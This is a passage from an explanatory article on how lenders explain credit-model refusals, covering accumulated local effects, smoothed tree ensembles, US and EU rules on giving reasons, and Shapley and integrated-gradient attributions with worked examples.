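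The accumulated local effects method uses differences between predictions instead of derivatives, so it works for trees. It also needs only two predictions per person, however many intervals the curve has, while a partial dependence curve with 50 points needs 50. For the 30,162 census records in one of Apley's examples, that is about 60,000 predictions instead of 1.5 million.

| Tool | Question it answers |
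|---|---|
| Forward marginal effect | How much would this person's prediction change after this step? |
| Individual conditional expectation | What would the model predict for this person at each value of the input? |
| Partial dependence | What would the average prediction be if everyone had this value? |
| Marginal plot | What is the average prediction for people who have about this value? |
| Accumulated local effects | How does the prediction change, on average, when people near each value move slightly? |

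Accumulated local effects suit a validator who wants to know how a model uses an input across a portfolio. They don't explain one person's score, because each part of the curve comes from different people. The curve's change between 20% and 90% utilisation adds up the effects of small changes in utilisation for many applicants, none of whom is moved across the whole range.

When inputs interact strongly, neither kind of average curve is reliable. If the prediction is x₁ times x₂ and the two inputs are positively correlated, partial dependence gives a flat line for x₁, while accumulated local effects give a U-shaped curve. Apley doesn't think either curve is clearly right and recommends looking at the two inputs together.

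Accumulated local effects also don't fully solve the problem of balance, limit and utilisation. Moving utilisation from 78% to 80% while balance and limit stay fixed still creates an impossible applicant, only a less extreme one. *Model Interpretation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2018), from Wells Fargo's model risk group, proposes a version for correlated inputs based on total derivatives, which combine an input's own effect with the effects of other inputs that change along with it. This is closer to what happens to real borrowers, but it no longer isolates the effect of one input.

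Researchers also use accumulated local effects to rank inputs. Christensen and colleagues did this for their volatility forecasts and found that broadly the same inputs mattered most across models, though their order differed. Zhu and Apley (2025) argue in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* that the most common ranking methods need predictions far outside the training data when inputs are highly correlated, and that rankings based on accumulated local effects avoid this.

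### Smoothed copies

Another way to handle the flat parts is to smooth them and then take ordinary slopes. In *Improving Random Forests by Smoothing*, Liu, Luong and colleagues (2025) replace the prediction at a point with the average prediction over randomly shifted points around it. A person near a split then gets a weighted average of the values on both sides, and the weights change gradually as her inputs change. The justification is that the position of a split is uncertain, since a tree that splits at 0.75 might have split at 0.73 with a different sample of borrowers.

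If an analyst smooths the two-tree model this way with normally distributed shifts, the results for the applicant at 0.80 depend on the shifts' standard deviation.

| Width of the smoothing | Default probability | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 35.4% | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 32.6% | 0.85 |
| 0.10 | 30.0% | 0.60 |

The smoothed model has a slope, but its size depends on the width the analyst chooses, much as the numerical slope depends on the chosen step. The smoothed model also gives different predictions from the model that makes the decisions. At exactly 50% utilisation, the decision model gives an applicant 11.9%, so she would be approved at a cutoff of 15%. With a width of 0.05, the smoothed model gives 15.4%, which is above the cutoff. A lender that used the smoothed model to advise her would tell her to pay off more than she needs to.

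Liu and Luong's team choose the widths by testing each tree on records left out of its training, which is less arbitrary. They also rescale the smoothed predictions, because smoothing shrinks them and can shift their average. Rescaling corrects the predictions overall but can't make them match the original ones at every point.

Other methods make the trees themselves smooth. *BooST* (2018) replaces the yes-or-no tests with gradual transitions. According to the paper, the derivatives of a single smooth tree are "completely unreliable", so the method adds up many such trees to make the derivatives more stable.

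A third method is to train a simpler model on the ensemble's predictions and interpret that model instead. *Explainable Neural Networks based on Additive Index Models* (2018) does this with a neural network designed to be readable. *Function Trees* (2024) fits readable trees to three ensembles trained on simulated data and reports root-mean-square errors of 0.13, 0.053 and 0.19. The last error is for a boosted classifier, where the simpler model recovered all the true effects and interactions. But if that error is in log odds, an applicant whom the simpler model puts exactly at a 15% cutoff could easily be at 12.7% or 17.6% in the real model. The simpler model may be good enough to show a validator which inputs matter, but a refused applicant near the cutoff needs the real model's prediction.

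A lender can avoid this gap by using the smooth model to make the decisions. Liu and Luong's team found some evidence that this needn't reduce accuracy when they tested smoothed forests of ten trees on ten data sets, with 50 to 500 training cases each. The smoothed forests beat ordinary ten-tree forests in at least 93% of comparisons, and ordinary 100-tree forests in 64%. But all the tasks were to predict a quantity, none involved loan default, and lenders usually have far more records. The smoothed forest also takes longer to score each person, because it has to weigh every leaf of every tree instead of following one path through each.

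## What the law requires lenders to explain

A US lender that rejects an application has to give the applicant its main reasons, and European law lets people ask how an automated system assessed them. These rules rarely specify a calculation, so lenders choose their own method. Attribution suits most of the rules better than the marginal effects described in the last three sections.

### Specific reasons for a refusal

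The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is the US law against discrimination in lending. Congress added a duty to give reasons in 1976, and the federal rule Regulation B sets out the details. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either state its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The same duty applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or declines to raise a credit limit.

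The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. Under Regulation B, it isn't enough to say that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The lender in our example therefore can't just tell the refused applicant that her default probability was 0.20 and the cutoff was 0.15.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gives most of the practical detail in *Comment for 1002.9*, its official comments on this part of the rule. A lender that refuses credit based on a credit score may name only factors that the system scored, and it must include every factor that was a principal reason. There is no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

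The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. The CFPB's example is that a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. Our applicant's notice could therefore say only "utilisation", and she would probably guess that hers was too high. The direction is harder to guess when a model behaves oddly, as in the ensemble where one more missed payment lowered Omar's predicted risk. The lender must also name factors, such as the age of a car, whose link to repayment may puzzle the applicant.

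The notice's limited content only partly serves its purpose. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which the agency has since withdrawn, quotes the Senate report on the 1976 amendments. The senators wanted refused applicants to be able to improve their credit standing, and to correct the lender if it had acted on wrong information. Naming a factor gives applicants some help in correcting errors. If the lender recorded a utilisation of 85% and the true figure is 58%, the word "utilisation" at least suggests what to check. It helps an applicant much less in improving her credit standing, because she doesn't learn how far her utilisation would have to fall.

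The limit of about four reasons suits a scorecard with a dozen inputs better than an ensemble with hundreds. If a model spreads an applicant's shortfall evenly over 40 inputs, four reasons account for only a tenth of it. The lender could merge related inputs, such as ten measures of card use, into one reason, but that reason would be less specific. Regulation B's sample forms don't solve the problem either, because a lender that ticks the nearest box when its real reason isn't listed has not complied.

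When a lender uses both a model and a loan officer, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. Our applicant's score was too low, so her reasons come from the model. If she had passed the scoring stage and an officer had then refused her, the reasons would have to come from the officer's review, even if the model had scored the same factors. If a lender sends a borderline application to an officer to decide, the reasons for a refusal must come from both stages. A lender that refuses automatically because of one fact, such as a past bankruptcy, must name that fact.

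### The two comparison methods

A principal reason is a factor on which the applicant did badly compared with other people, so the lender needs a reference group. The CFPB describes two acceptable choices in comment 9(b)(2)-5:

- The near-cutoff comparison uses applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum passing score.
- The all-applicants comparison uses everyone who applied.

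In both methods, the lender subtracts the applicant's points on each factor from the group's average. The factors with the largest shortfalls are the reasons for refusal. Bücker and colleagues essentially use the all-applicants comparison for the home equity scorecard, since they subtract the average applicant's points.

The refused applicant scored 527 points against a cutoff of 537. Her lender's formula subtracts 14.4 points for each missed payment, 4.3 for each ten percentage points of utilisation, and 1.7 for each thousand dollars borrowed. The group averages below, which are invented, give a typical score of 538 for people near the cutoff and 565 for all applicants.

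| | Missed payments | Utilisation | Loan amount (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 1 | 85% | 20,000 |
| Average near the cutoff | 0.4 | 80% | 20,000 |
| Her shortfall against them | 8.7 points | 2.2 points | 0 |
| Average of all applicants | 0.3 | 40% | 15,000 |
| Her shortfall against them | 10.1 points | 19.5 points | 8.7 points |

The applicant's main reason for refusal is the missed payment if the lender compares her with people near the cutoff, and utilisation if it compares her with all applicants. Both notices would be lawful and would describe the model accurately, but the first would lead her to think about her payment record and the second about her card balance.

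The near-cutoff comparison seems closer to what an applicant means by "why was I refused?", since it compares her with people who were only just approved. Its shortfalls add up to the 11 points that separate her from them. The all-applicants comparison explains why she is below average, but many below-average applicants get loans. The drawback of the near-cutoff comparison is that few people score just above the cutoff, so their averages are noisier and can shift when the lender moves the cutoff.

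Loan amount is not a reason in the near-cutoff comparison, because people near the cutoff ask for as much as she does. Yet she would have been approved if she had asked for 14,000 dollars instead of 20,000. Neither comparison tests which changes would reverse the decision, so a lender can follow the comment exactly without telling her the easiest way to get approved.

The CFPB also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either comparison. This lets lenders use ensembles, which don't assign points to each factor and so need an attribution method instead. The test is loose because the two approved comparisons can themselves disagree about the leading reason. A lender could defend quite different lists of reasons for the same applicant by choosing which comparison its method resembles.

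### The separate list of score factors

A refused applicant may get a second list of factors under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), the US law on credit reports. If a lender used a credit score in its decision, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it. The limit rises to five if one of them is the number of inquiries, meaning recent requests by lenders to see the applicant's credit file.

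The FCRA factors explain the score, and the ECOA reasons explain the lender's decision. Lenders often buy the score from a credit bureau and combine it with other information, so the two lists needn't match. Our applicant's bureau score might be low because of a short credit history and several recent inquiries. Neither is an input to her lender's formula, so the lender couldn't list them as its reasons for refusing her. The CFPB states that listing the FCRA factors does not satisfy the duty to give specific reasons. Neither does disclosing that the lender consulted a credit report. If overdue debts on the report led to the refusal, the notice has to mention them.

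Lenders can put both lists in one letter, and the sample forms are laid out that way. An applicant may then read eight factors, half of them about a score that played only a small part in the decision. It would help if the lender explained which list was which.

The FCRA duties apply when the lender relies on information from outside sources, not on what the applicant supplied or what was already in the lender's files. In *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), the payments news site PYMNTS gives the example of a borrower refused after a check of her rental history. Her rights depend on how the lender got the record. If a reporting company supplied it, the lender has to identify the company.

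### Complex models after the withdrawn circular

In its 2022 circular, the CFPB took the position that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence. In a footnote, the CFPB warned that methods that explain a model after the fact approximate the model, so the lender has to be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

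The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The circular was the agency's interpretation of ECOA, section 1002.9 of Regulation B and the official comments, all of which still apply. None of them has an exception for complicated models. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed changes to other parts of Regulation B, including its treatment of practices that have discriminatory effects without discriminatory intent, but not to section 1002.9.

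A lender whose attribution method picks the wrong factors seems to be in breach, with or without the footnote, because the comments require the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The CFPB is no longer likely to pursue the point, at least under its present leadership, but refused applicants can also sue under ECOA. They would have trouble finding out that a reason was wrong, since they see only the notice and not the model.

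### Guidance for bank supervisors

Bank supervisors are more interested in whether a model is sound than in what a lender tells an applicant. The Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC jointly issued the April 2026 guidance on model risk, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets and sets no enforceable standards. Examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices.

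In the part of the guidance on validation, the regulators write that examining a model's theoretical construction may be important for some models, while for others it may be more practical to use interpretability measures or benchmark the model against others. The guidance doesn't define interpretability measures, so a validator could use slopes, forward differences, accumulated local effects or attributions. Forward differences have an advantage for models that a bank buys from a vendor, because a validator can compute them without the code and data, which the regulators acknowledge a vendor may withhold. The validator changes an input, scores the case again and compares the results.

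Regulators left generative AI and AI agents out of SR 26-2 because these are new and changing fast. The OCC then covered them in a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November as Bulletin 2026-54. The OCC takes the term from a presidential order of September 2026 and uses it for the technologies that US law has until now called artificial intelligence. The framework lists credit decisions among the uses of these technologies, but according to a footnote, the earlier model risk principles apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic. A gradient-boosted credit score therefore falls mainly under the April guidance, while an agent that reads bank statements and recommends a refusal falls mainly under the November framework.

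*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists explainability among the factors a bank could weigh when it classifies the risk of a use, along with how reversible the decision is and how much it affects the customer. The framework sets no enforceable requirements. It states that an opaque system can make an outcome harder to explain, and that using one does not change a bank's legal duties. Regulation B therefore still applies in full when a bank uses the agent that reads bank statements. Asking the agent to write out its reasons would not be enough unless the bank could show that the agent had actually used them.

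Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns on financial regulation, had written to Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee in August about explainability and model risk. On 23 November, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service, it criticised the OCC's framework for leaving borrowers behind and missing key aspects of risk management. The complaint about borrowers accurately describes the framework, which is written for examiners and gives refused applicants no new rights. But the OCC could not have removed their existing rights in such a document either, and weaker enforcement of existing rules is probably the bigger problem for borrowers.

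Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr raised a different concern in the same month. PYMNTS reported his warning that rent and employment records used in lending decisions can act as proxies for unfair lending. Barr gave two speeches on AI that month, one about inequality on 12 November and one about financial stability on 16 November.

A notice of reasons does little to reveal proxies. If a lender truthfully gives "rental history" as the reason for refusing an applicant, nobody can tell from the notice whether rental history is standing in for race. Finding out requires comparing many applicants from different groups, for example by checking whether the factor still predicts default within each group. Courts have nevertheless treated the duty to give reasons as a safeguard against discrimination, on the theory that lenders who must explain their decisions will make them more carefully. That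 may well work against a loan officer's prejudice, but it works less well when a model discriminates through an ordinary-looking input, because the lender may not know that this is happening.

### Colorado

As originally passed in 2024, Colorado's law on automated decisions went further than Regulation B. It covered lending along with areas such as jobs and housing. A company that used a high-risk AI system to make a decision against someone had to tell that person the principal reasons, how much and in what way the system had contributed, what kinds of data it had processed and where the data came from. The person could correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, appeal to a human reviewer.

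The required reasons were still an attribution, but the chance to correct the data would have made them more useful. Someone who learns only that "income" counted against her can't tell whether the lender had the right figure. Legislators have since revisited the law, first postponing it in 2025, and the attorney general can make rules under it, so the 2024 text may not reflect what a lender in Colorado has to do now.

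### European data protection law

The European Union has no close equivalent of the US notice. Its main rules on explaining credit scores come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data generally. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Article 15 lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

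It was long unclear whether these articles applied to companies that calculate credit scores, since the lender makes the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice settled this in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau (C-634/21). A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. It gave her the score and a general outline of its methods, but withheld the inputs and their weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information to lenders.

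The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Had it ruled otherwise, the bureau would owe applicants no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the lender couldn't provide one because it didn't have the model. The ruling depends on how a lender uses the score, so it may not apply to a bureau whose score is only a minor input to the lender's own assessment.

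In February 2025 the Court ruled on what the explanation must contain, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a detailed account of every step in the calculation doesn't meet the standard. The complexity of a model doesn't excuse the company from explaining it.

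The judges also wrote that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This suggestion is directly relevant to marginal effects. They gave it as an example of an adequate answer, not a requirement, and left the choice to the Austrian court.

The suggestion's meaning depends on what counts as the result. If the result is the credit profile, as it is elsewhere in the judgment, the company would report a forward difference. Our refused applicant would learn that with utilisation ten points lower, her default probability would have been 17.7% instead of 20%. If the result is the refusal, she would get a counterfactual explanation, that she would have been approved with a utilisation of 61%. The phrase "to what extent" suggests the forward difference, but the counterfactual is more useful to her,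 because the lender would still have refused her at 17.7%.

Either way, the judges did not specify which data to vary or by how much, so the difficulties described in earlier sections apply here too. A company that uses a tree ensemble could truthfully report that a small change would make no difference, so to answer honestly it would have to report the effect of a change large enough to matter to the applicant.

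Companies may also object that such answers give away their models, which is true of a small logistic regression. The formula in our example has a constant and three coefficients, so a rival could recover all of it from four well-chosen predictions. Recovering an ensemble would take far more predictions. The Court rejected trade secrecy as a blanket excuse and found that the GDPR precludes an Austrian rule that generally denied access when a business secret was at stake. A company that wants to withhold information has to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests case by case.

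### The AI Act and the Consumer Credit Directive

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Developers of these systems must document them, manage their risks, design them for human oversight, and make them transparent enough for a lender to interpret the output. Lenders must assess a system's effects on people's fundamental rights before using it. These duties were to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring.

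Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so it would matter most when a loan officer makes the decision with some help from a score. It is less clear whether this right is also delayed until December 2027, because it is not in the chapter that contains the high-risk duties.

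It is also unclear whether an ordinary scorecard counts as an AI system under the Act. The definition depends on whether a system infers how to produce its outputs, and European Commission guidelines from February 2025 exclude some uses of logistic regression. Poretschkin and Naeven built the two scorecards described earlier to examine this question. If scorecards are outside the Act, a lender could avoid the Act's high-risk duties by keeping a simpler model, though the GDPR would still apply.

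The new Consumer Credit Directive, which EU countries had to apply from 20 November 2026, is more specific to lending. It covers most consumer loans up to 100,000 euros but not mortgages. If a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess creditworthiness, the applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic, its risks and its effect on the decision. She can also give her point of view and ask a person to review both the assessment and the decision. Unlike the protections in the SCHUFA ruling, these rights don't depend on how heavily the lender relied on the score.

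When a review follows, the explanation must be detailed enough for the applicant to contest the decision. Our applicant needs the values the lender used and the comparison it made. She might point out, for example, that her missed payment was a bank's error. A ranking of factors without values would leave her little to contest.

### Which question each rule asks

The US rules on refusals call for attributions, while bank supervisors are mostly interested in sensitivity. European law is less definite. The table shows which type of explanation most closely matches each set of requirements.

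| Rule | Who gets the explanation | Closest question |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B, principal reasons | Refused applicant | Attribution, against people near the cutoff or all applicants |
| FCRA, key factors | Refused applicant | Attribution, for the credit score only |
| SR 26-2 | Validators and examiners | Sensitivity, as one option among several |
| OCC Bulletin 2026-54 | Examiners | None in particular |
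| Colorado's 2024 text | Person decided against | Attribution, with a chance to correct the data |
| GDPR, after Dun & Bradstreet Austria | Anyone who asks about a covered decision | Sensitivity or counterfactual, as one adequate answer |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected by the decision | Attribution, loosely |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Applicant who asks | Attribution, with a human review |

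None of these rules requires a lender to tell a refused applicant what would have got her approved. Regulation B comes close for one input, the loan amount, because it lets a lender refuse the original request and make a counteroffer in the same letter. The CFPB provides a sample form for this. Our applicant's lender could refuse her 20,000 dollars, give the missed payment and her utilisation as its reasons, and offer 14,000. This would be more useful to her than a counterfactual explanation of what the model would have done, because she could accept the loan.

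## Attribution: which factors account for a refusal

On a scorecard, the points for one factor don't depend on the other factors, so a lender can find the reasons for a refusal by subtracting the applicant's points on each factor from those of a comparison applicant. In most tree ensembles, one factor's effect does depend on the others. Several factors can then jointly produce part of the gap between the two applicants' scores, and the lender needs a rule for dividing that part among them.

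### Dividing a joint effect

Suppose a lender's model has two yes-or-no factors that interact.

| High utilisation | Missed payment | Log odds of default | Default probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | −3.0 | 4.7% |
| Yes | No | −2.0 | 11.9% |
| No | Yes | −2.5 | 7.6% |
| Yes | Yes | −0.5 | 37.8% |

An applicant with high utilisation and a missed payment scores 2.5 higher than an approved applicant with neither. To divide this difference between the two factors, the lender could start from the approved applicant's record and change one factor at a time, but the result depends on the order. If utilisation changes first, it adds 1.0 and the missed payment then adds 1.5, so the missed payment looks like the main reason. If the missed payment comes first, it adds 0.5 and utilisation then adds 2.0, so utilisation looks like the main reason. The model gives no basis for choosing either order.

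The Shapley value is the average over all orders. Utilisation gets (1.0 + 2.0)/2 = 1.5 and the missed payment gets (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1.0, which add up to 2.5. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the rule in 1953 to share the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. For n factors, the part that goes to factor i is

φᵢ = sum over S of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here S runs over every set of factors that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of factors in it. The term v(S) is the score when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the rest are absent. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the factors in which exactly those in S come before i.

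Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, reach the same averages from a direct argument about refused applicants. They also apply the rule to a logistic regression with a product term. Each factor's share of that term is the difference between the two applicants on that factor, multiplied by their average on the other factor and by the term's coefficient. The earlier model has coefficients of 0.4 per ten points of utilisation, 0.5 per missed payment and 0.2 on their product. The refused applicant uses 80% of her limit and has missed one payment, and the approved one uses 40% and has missed none. The product term accounts for 1.6 of the gap between them, of which utilisation gets 0.2 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.4 and the missed payment 0.2 × 1 × 6 = 1.2. With the separate terms added, utilisation gets 2.0 and the missed payment 1.7.

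Shapley proved that only his rule has all four of these properties. The parts add up to the gap, factors that play identical roles get equal parts, a factor that never changes the score gets zero, and when two models are added together, each factor's part is the sum of its parts in the two models. Because of the last property, software can compute the parts for each tree in an ensemble separately and add them up.

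The uniqueness proof for Shapley values does not by itself settle how to explain a refusal. It takes as given v(S), the score when only the factors in S are present, but a credit model has no built-in score for an applicant with some factors "absent". *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) argues that different ways of supplying this score give such different results that the uniqueness proof becomes meaningless. A lender has to choose the reference group, the values that replace absent factors, and whether to divide log odds or probabilities among the factors.

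### What the lender has to choose

Nair and colleagues write that lenders commonly use a reference with the best or nearly the best value on every factor, and suggest that something like the median would be more reasonable. A reference of all zeros is a poor choice. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that it can give counterintuitive results because the meaning of zero is often arbitrary. For example, a borrower with all zeros has no missed payments, which is excellent, but also no credit history, which is bad.

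The most favourable reference for the applicant is the nearest record that would win approval, because the comparison then also serves as a counterfactual explanation. But Nair and colleagues note that the lender has only an estimate of where the approval boundary lies, and that every refused applicant gets a different reference, which is hard to explain to several customers at once.

Lenders can also use a group as the reference, as both comparisons in Regulation B do. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that the attribution against a group is the average of the attributions against each member, when absent factors take the members' values. Averaging the members into one typical person first gives the same answer only for linear models. In the two-tree model described earlier, the log odds are −1.4 at a utilisation of 70% and −0.6 at 80% or 90%. For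 an applicant at 80%, the attribution to utilisation is 0.8 against a reference at 70% and 0 against one at 90%, which averages 0.4. Against a single reference at the average utilisation of 80%, the attribution is 0.

If the reference is a single person, absent factors take that person's values. If it is a group, there are two ways to fill them in. The *interventional* method draws the values from the whole group, regardless of the applicant's other factors. The *conditional* method draws them only from people who resemble the applicant on the factors already known.

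Suppose a model uses total utilisation but not the nearly identical average utilisation per card, and the gap is 0.8. The interventional method attributes all of it to total utilisation. The conditional method attributes 0.4 to each, even though the model doesn't use the per-card figure, because that figure reveals the total. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* has a similar case, in which an input with a coefficient of zero gets the same attribution as one the model uses.

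*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) describes the interventional method as true to the model and the conditional one as true to the data, and argues that the choice should depend on the application. For a refusal notice, the interventional method seems the better fit, because a US lender may name only factors that its system scored. However, the method mixes two people's records, which can produce an impossible record, such as one whose utilisation doesn't match its balance and limit. Lenders can avoid the worst of this by replacing linked inputs together as one block.

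The scale matters less in simple cases. In the example with two factors, utilisation accounts for 18.7 of the 33.0 percentage points between the probabilities and the missed payment for 14.3, a split of 57% to 43%, compared with 60% to 40% in log odds. With two factors and one reference, the same factor always has the larger share on both scales, because the larger share goes to whichever factor raises the score more on its own.

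With more factors, changing the scale of the model's output can change their order. In *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019) converted a neural network's output into percentile ranks, as a lender might if it approves a fixed share of applicants. The top four inputs kept their order, but the ninth moved up to fifth. Nair's team prefer log odds, since models are usually simpler on that scale. Log odds also keep the explanation closest to scorecard points.

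### Shapley values for trees

The formula needs a score for every set of factors, about 1,000 scores for 10 factors and a million for 20. Nair and colleagues consider 20 factors manageable, but many ensembles have hundreds of inputs.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, solved this for trees with an algorithm called TreeSHAP. The calculation of v(S) for one tree starts at the top. At a test on a factor in S, it follows the applicant's branch. At any other test, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training records that took it. The weighted average of the leaves is v(S).

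Repeating this for every set would take far too long. TreeSHAP instead makes one pass through the tree and tracks what proportion of the sets of each size reaches each branch. It needs the sizes because the weights in Shapley's formula depend on them. The running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. A model with 1,000 trees of depth ten and 100 inputs took 0.08 seconds to explain.

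Their worked example is a tree that scores the risk of a disease. The score is 90 for a patient with a fever and a cough, 10 for a cough alone and 0 otherwise. The four combinations are equally common, so the average is 25. If we know only that a patient has a fever, the average is 45, and if we know only about a cough, it is 50. The parts are

- fever: ½ × [(45 − 25) + (90 − 50)] = 30
- cough: ½ × [(50 − 25) + (90 − 45)] = 35

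An older method follows the patient down the tree and credits each factor with the change in the average at its test. It considers the factors only in the order the tree tests them. This tree tests for a cough first, so the cough gets 25 and the fever 40, even though the cough has the larger effect.

The original TreeSHAP, known as the path-dependent version, has a weaker form of that problem. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of two trees that make identical predictions but whose inputs TreeSHAP ranks differently.

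For example, a credit model gives log odds of −3 to anyone with low utilisation, −2 to people with high utilisation and no missed payments, and 0 to people with high utilisation and a missed payment. Among 100 past borrowers, 30 had high utilisation and a missed payment, 20 had only high utilisation, 10 had only a missed payment, and 40 had neither. One tree tests utilisation first and another tests missed payments first, but both make the same prediction for every applicant. An applicant with high utilisation and a missed payment gets log odds of 0, which is 1.9 above the borrowers' average of −1.9.

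| Method | Utilisation | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree that tests utilisation first | 1.300 | 0.600 |
| Path-dependent, tree that tests missed payments first | 0.725 | 1.175 |
| Interventional, either tree | 1.100 | 0.800 |

Under the path-dependent method, the main reason for refusal depends on how the software arranged the tree, even though the arrangement doesn't affect the applicant's score. The method averages either over all borrowers or only over those who passed an earlier test, depending on which test comes first. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) traces the problem to an implicit assumption that the input in a test is independent of the remaining inputs. Filom's team prove that the path-dependent values need not approach either the interventional or the conditional values, however much data there is.

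The interventional version of TreeSHAP avoids this because it depends only on the predictions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the disagreement between the two versions as now widely recognised. The interventional version is slower because its running time grows with the number of reference records. Filom and colleagues report that the software's documentation recommends using between 100 and 1,000 records, and that the variance of the error is inversely proportional to the number used.

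The interventional version has another advantage for refusals because the lender supplies the reference records and can use applicants who narrowly passed. The path-dependent version always compares the applicant with the training sample. If the lender oversampled defaulters, missed payments are more common in that sample than among real applicants, so the applicant's own missed payment will seem less remarkable.

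### Slopes along a path

Slopes are quick to compute for a smooth model, but the factor with the largest slope may not have the largest attribution, as in the first section. Suppose the log odds are −5 + 4 × utilisation + 0.06 × loan amount in thousands of dollars, and utilisation above 60% counts as 60%. An applicant uses 85% of her credit limit and asks for $20,000. The lender compares her with an approved applicant who uses 30% and asked for $19,000.

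| Input | Slope at her position | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 0 | 1.20 |
| Loan amount | 0.06 per thousand dollars | 0.06 |

Utilisation accounts for nearly the whole gap, but lowering it by ten percentage points wouldn't change her score. Borrowing 3,000 dollars less would lower her default probability from 19.8% to 17.1%, though the loan amount is hardly a reason for her refusal. A lender that ranked the reasons for refusal by slope would name the wrong factor, and one that based its advice on the attribution would suggest a small cut in utilisation that wouldn't help her.

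Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, turn slopes into an attribution by adding them up along a straight line from the reference r to the applicant x. Their method, integrated gradients, gives input i

(xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(r + t(x − r))/∂xᵢ dt

The integral is the average slope along the line. In the example, utilisation rises from 30% to 85%, and the slope with respect to utilisation is 4 until utilisation reaches 60% and zero afterwards. The average slope is therefore 4 × 30/55 = 2.18, and multiplying it by the difference in utilisation, 0.55, gives 1.20. The parts calculated this way always add up to the gap.

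For a logistic regression, integrated gradients give the same proportions in log odds and in probability, because every input's slope in probability contains the same factor p(1 − p). The predicted probability for the refused applicant from the first section is ten percentage points above that of her comparison. The method attributes 7.4 of those points to utilisation and 2.6 to the loan amount, the same shares as in her log-odds gap of 0.81.

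Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree when inputs interact. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function equal to the smaller of two inputs, where one input rises from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients give the first input all the credit because it is the smaller one all along the straight line between the start and end points, while Shapley values give each input half. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". Integrated gradients need much less computation for a model with many inputs, since between 20 and 300 slope calculations are enough.

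Integrated gradients don't work for trees, because the slope of a tree's score is zero almost everywhere and the formula would give every input zero credit. Merrill and his colleagues at ZestFinance, a company that built lending models, extended the method to trees. Generalized integrated gradients follow the same straight line and add up slopes wherever the score is smooth. Where the line crosses a split, the method assigns the whole jump in the score to the input that the split tests. If the line crosses several splits at the same point, the method divides the jump among the inputs they test, using Shapley's weights.

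The method of Merrill and colleagues can be applied to mixed ensembles. A lender might, for example, feed the outputs of a boosted tree model and a neural network into a third model, then convert the result into a rank. According to Merrill and colleagues, TreeSHAP can't follow a score through such a conversion correctly unless the inputs are independent, which credit data almost never are. They tested their method on ensembles of trees and a neural network, trained on public data about forest types. The results show that the method can process such models, but not that its attributions are correct, because nobody knows the true ones. In a test on artificial data, the method gave essentially no attribution to an added input that was pure noise, and all of it to one that equalled the outcome.

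They also claim that their results are objective, since only one attribution satisfies their conditions, whereas Shapley values depend on how the analyst fills in absent inputs. This claim is too strong because the lender still has to choose a reference. The result can be oddly sensitive to that choice, since one of their conditions is that only scores on or very near the line matter.

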